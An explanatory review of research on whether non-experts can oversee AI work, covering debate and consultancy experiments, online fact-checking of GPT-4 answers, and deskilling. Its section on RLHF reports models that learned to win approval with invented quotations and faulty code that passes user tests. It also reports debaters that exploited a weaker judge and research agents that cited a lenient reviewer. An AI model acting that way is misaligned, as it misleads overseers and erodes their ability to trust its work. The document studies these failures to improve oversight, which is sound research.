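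Someone without knowledge of the subject can test the scoring rules by asking the AI system for the best possible argument that, for example, a bridge is safe and the best possible argument that it isn't. If both score highly, the rules allow persuasive arguments for false conclusions and need tightening. If only one scores highly, it may still be wrong, because the reviewers may share a mistaken belief that favours it. The proposal is for future AI systems that can predict people's judgements accurately and try equally hard on both sides. Reviewers could check a simple logical step with no knowledge of bridges, but a prediction that they would accept an assumption about rusting steel is only as reliable as their knowledge of steel.

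## Where do non-expert overseers fail?

A non-expert overseer has to accept or reject an AI system's work without being able to do that work. Researchers study when and why these overseers go wrong by giving them questions that experts have already answered.

### Checking an AI answer with online research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each one was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a last estimate. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check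 its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with the research questions and 74% without them. Accepting every answer unread would have been slightly more accurate and would have avoided 16 hours of research.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated a lack of contradicting information as confirmation. One wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

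Failing to find an error in an answer is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have exposed one. Suppose a search exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, a search that finds nothing should raise confidence from 75% to about 79%. If the search exposes 80% of wrong answers, confidence should rise to about 94%. A person who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell which kind of search they have done. GPT-4's research questions were not much help, because experts thought only 39% of the questions for its 12 wrong answers would point a layperson in the right direction.

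An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam questions that tested knowledge, people who ended up wrong had sent more messages than those who ended up right (5.6 on average, against 4.5), and people who sent none were the most accurate. This may be because harder questions lead to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering if you know the answer and trusting the model if you don't. This strategy can beat both the person and the model because the person corrects the model on subjects they know, but it provides no oversight on any other subject.

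### One adviser or two

In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so trusting the adviser is no better than guessing.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most of them student debaters, debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

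In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after debates between language models, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

But a judge who hasn't read a story lacks only information and will understand a quotation from it, whereas a judge who doesn't know medicine may have every page of a clinical report and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to the second case in 2024, when they used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones in mathematics, programming and logic without hiding any text from the judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in these subjects. Debate also didn't consistently help judges do better than when they answered the questions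 themselves.

Two more recent experiments tested people on scientific claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debates about COVID-19 with 448 consultancies. The judges, who could not see the articles that the AI advisers cited, were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Consultancies also made judges who stayed wrong more confident.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false belief about their topic. In the basic experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change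 that could easily be due to chance.

That paper's title makes a stronger claim than these figures justify. Because the debate group started below 50%, random guessing would also have improved its score. The percentages imply that the group had 92 judges, and a score of 57.6% among so few people is not clearly better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores is also small enough to be chance. The experiment suggests that a short debate can correct some false beliefs, but the judges still gave the wrong answer about 40% of the time afterward.

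AI models made less consistent judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three AI judges discuss each debate. In panels of copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave in to the other two 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge that alone had the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

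### Models that learn to win approval

Companies often train language models on human ratings, so a model may learn to produce answers that look right to the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing models before and after such training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five people each had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience each had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own test cases.

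Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often. The table shows how often people approved work that was wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
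| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some of the wrong programs passed all of those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but 27% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

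Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that gave the rewards never received the stories. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could improve mainly by becoming more persuasive. When they used a newer model and supplied the full stories in one of the three settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

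This weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for the reading tasks. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, and the flaws in the training don't explain why people accepted the wrong answers. Readers who had the passage and three minutes to check still approved about two-thirds of the errors made by a model that had learned to sound right.

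### Five causes of error

People may trust an argument because it reads well. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that bad mathematicians used to write badly too and emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal." Suppose that 80% of sound proofs read well but only 20% of flawed ones do. Seeing that a proof reads well then multiplies the odds that it is sound by four. If AI systems raise the share of flawed proofs that read well to 80%, seeing that a proof reads well no longer changes those odds. In Vels (2026), *AI in math*, Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, describes the same temptation to trust a well-worded text.

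The best evidence of this effect is a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI explanations made people faster at checking facts but led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. Neither this experiment nor the one by Wen and colleagues varied the quality of the writing while keeping the argument the same, so they can't separate the effect of good prose from that of a more consistent argument.

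Judges also fail when they can't recognise a false premise. In one of the reading tasks, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of figures, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. That evaluator could have searched the passage for the quotations, but an overseer of a bridge report may have no source text to search. A judge's existing beliefs can make this worse. Carro and colleagues found that people with a false general belief about a topic were more likely to accept specific false claims that fitted it. None of these experiments measured how often laypeople and experts notice a false premise planted in a long technical argument.

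An omission can mislead a judge even if everything on the page is true. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in consultancies to advisers who kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In a debate, an opponent can reveal an omission, but only if they notice it, and 46% of the errors in debates occurred because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

Experts can notice omissions because they know what other people have done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, and wrote its own paper. The original authors then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. They gave several reasons:

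- **Evidence.** The agents chose small or artificial data sets without a good reason. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.
- **Originality.** A reviewer recognised one paper's main contribution as something other researchers had already published.
- **Writing.** Both papers were so dense that the reviewers had trouble telling what mattered.

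A careful layperson might object to the paper's generalizing from a few signals to all signals. But only someone who had read the earlier work could see that the paper wasn't original. The poor writing is also slight evidence against Tao's point, since bad prose did accompany bad research in these two cases. The reviewers may have been harsher because they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could judge them.

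A fourth cause is that the judge reads a technical term in its everyday sense or understands it only in part. In the law of evidence, "hearsay" means a statement made outside court that a lawyer uses to prove that the statement is true, so the same sentence may or may not be hearsay depending on why the lawyer uses it. One participant in the study by Recchia and colleagues found several exceptions to the hearsay rule online, decided that they applied, and became more confident in a wrong answer. The participant's notes do not show whether misunderstanding the term caused the mistake, and none of the experiments counted mistakes of this kind.

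There is even less evidence on fatigue, because the debates studied were short. They had at most 600 words in the experiment by Carro and colleagues and about 1,000 in the one by Michael and colleagues. Even so, in a third of the wrong verdicts in the second experiment, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, leaving no chance for a reply. Judges lost a few points for each extra round, so they may not have stopped only out of impatience.

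Psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention fades during dull checking. Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Someone reading a 200-page report would probably also miss more errors as they went on, but nobody appears to have measured how a layperson's ability to find errors changes over the course of a long AI-written argument.

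### Is judging easier than producing?

People may be able to oversee systems more capable than they are if judging an argument is much easier than producing one. Four writers on AI safety disagree about how far this is true.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky took the most pessimistic position. He claimed that people could not check any output of a superhuman AI system before using it if that output were powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. The system would be better than people at the subject, and its output would act through a world too complicated for them to predict the results by inspection.

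John Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) argues that buyers who lack expertise often can't recognise it in others. His example is King Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. By then, a dairy farmer had protected his family by giving them cowpox, a milder disease. The king could afford any treatment, but thousands of people claimed to have one and he could not tell who was right.

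Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that it did not fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) sorts alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, by how it can be judged. Results are easy to judge when the research aims to improve a measurable score. For ordinary experimental science, researchers have established ways of assessing one another's work. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, such as an argument about how a system will behave in a situation that nobody can safely test. Carlsmith suggests using AI systems first for the research that people can judge,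 part of which could produce better ways of judging the rest. He also distinguishes judging work by its content from judging it by the process that produced it.

The experiments don't test Yudkowsky's claim directly. They use questions whose answers people already know, while he was writing about plans that no one has the knowledge to assess. Proof assistants let people check proofs they could not have written, but his argument is about consequences in the world, which don't affect whether a theorem is true. Laypeople also struggled when they had 20 minutes per question, but this is weak evidence that teams of experts with years and good tools would fail.

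Wentworth's argument fits the freelancers well, since they could not improve on trusting GPT-4. But his smallpox example leaves out a way to judge experts without becoming one. In 1721 doctors in London tested inoculation, an older and riskier method than cowpox, on six condemned prisoners. All six survived, and one later nursed smallpox patients without catching the disease. The test would be unacceptable today, but a king could understand its result without knowing any medicine. Judging experts by results works when the results appear soon and people can accept a failure, so it is of little use for checking a claim that a bridge will last fifty years.

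The evidence supports Christiano's position more when the judges are experts. The original authors had spent months answering their research questions but needed only days to judge the agents' papers. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors, and the agents' own reviewer did not accept a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think this suggests that the models were better at judging research than at doing it. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The AI reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

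Christiano and Wentworth are partly describing different people. In research and development, the person who checks the work usually has much of the knowledge needed to produce it, while Wentworth's buyer has none. For example, a structural engineer may find it far easier to check a bridge design than to produce one, but the mayor who commissioned the bridge may be unable to check it.

The two AI-written papers were experimental work, which falls in the middle of Carlsmith's range. None of these experiments tested people on conceptual research. Such a test would be hard to design because the experimenters would need to know which arguments were right, and experts disagree about that.

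### What helps

Michael and colleagues think training could prevent some errors, particularly judges' habit of ending a debate before the other side can reply. They told judges the right answer after each debate so the judges could learn from their mistakes, but had no comparison group without feedback. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers had all completed a shorter version of the task beforehand, so a little practice is not enough.

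Dividing an argument among many judges has not worked well so far. In a 2020 experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and combining their judgements did not give a reliable verdict.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in short summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model. The readers could also consult the texts being summarized. The debate experiments also suggest that an opponent helps, especially one who knows more than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another study they cite, AI debaters trained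 with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

Access to sources helps most when the judge can understand them and knows where to look. Genuine quotations from a story settle many questions about it. A layperson searching the internet can find a page on hearsay but may not realize that a different rule applies. In the online research study, research raised the probability that participants assigned to the right answer. But their trust in the adviser also rose when its answers were wrong, so part of the improvement must have come from greater trust in an adviser that was usually right.

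Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, yet the evaluators approved almost half of the trained model's faulty programs. Payment can't give judges knowledge or time they lack, but it may attract people who have both. Since 2024, a project at the University of Bern called ERROR has paid specialists to examine published papers, with a bonus for errors they find. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a bonus helps laypeople find errors in AI-written arguments. It would also need a penalty for false alarms, or people would report everything that looked odd.

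Carro and colleagues combined the separate verdicts of several people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the judgements met that standard, so an overseer who relied on them would have to leave most questions open.

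### Losing the ability to check

These methods still depend on experts for much of their input, including the criticisms, the right sources and the answers researchers use to test non-experts. People usually become experts by doing the kind of work that AI systems now do for them.

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes two possible futures for university mathematics. In one, AI takes over routine work and students concentrate on posing problems and judging results. In the other, students never develop that judgement, because people learn to spot a faulty integral by working through many themselves.

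Osano gives two reasons why mathematics teaching may not withstand language models as it did pocket calculators, which raised similar fears. A calculator can't build a mathematical model or write a proof, so students still had to learn how. It is also reliable at what it does, whereas a language model can be wrong about anything and sound as sure as when it is right. He proposes that students learn to do a kind of work before they give it to a language model, and give it only work they can check. He argues for this but has no experiment to support it. He also leaves open whether students need to do the routine work first or whether universities have just always taught mathematics that way.

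Experiments from other fields somewhat support the worry. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

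Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check programs written by an AI system.

Trained specialists may lose skill too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

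None of these studies lasted a year, and none followed people who check long technical arguments for a living. The effect on such people could take much longer to appear. An engineer who learned to do fatigue analysis by hand will probably be able to judge an AI system's analysis for years, but a company that stops giving this work to trainees may not find out what they failed to learn until the older engineers have retired.
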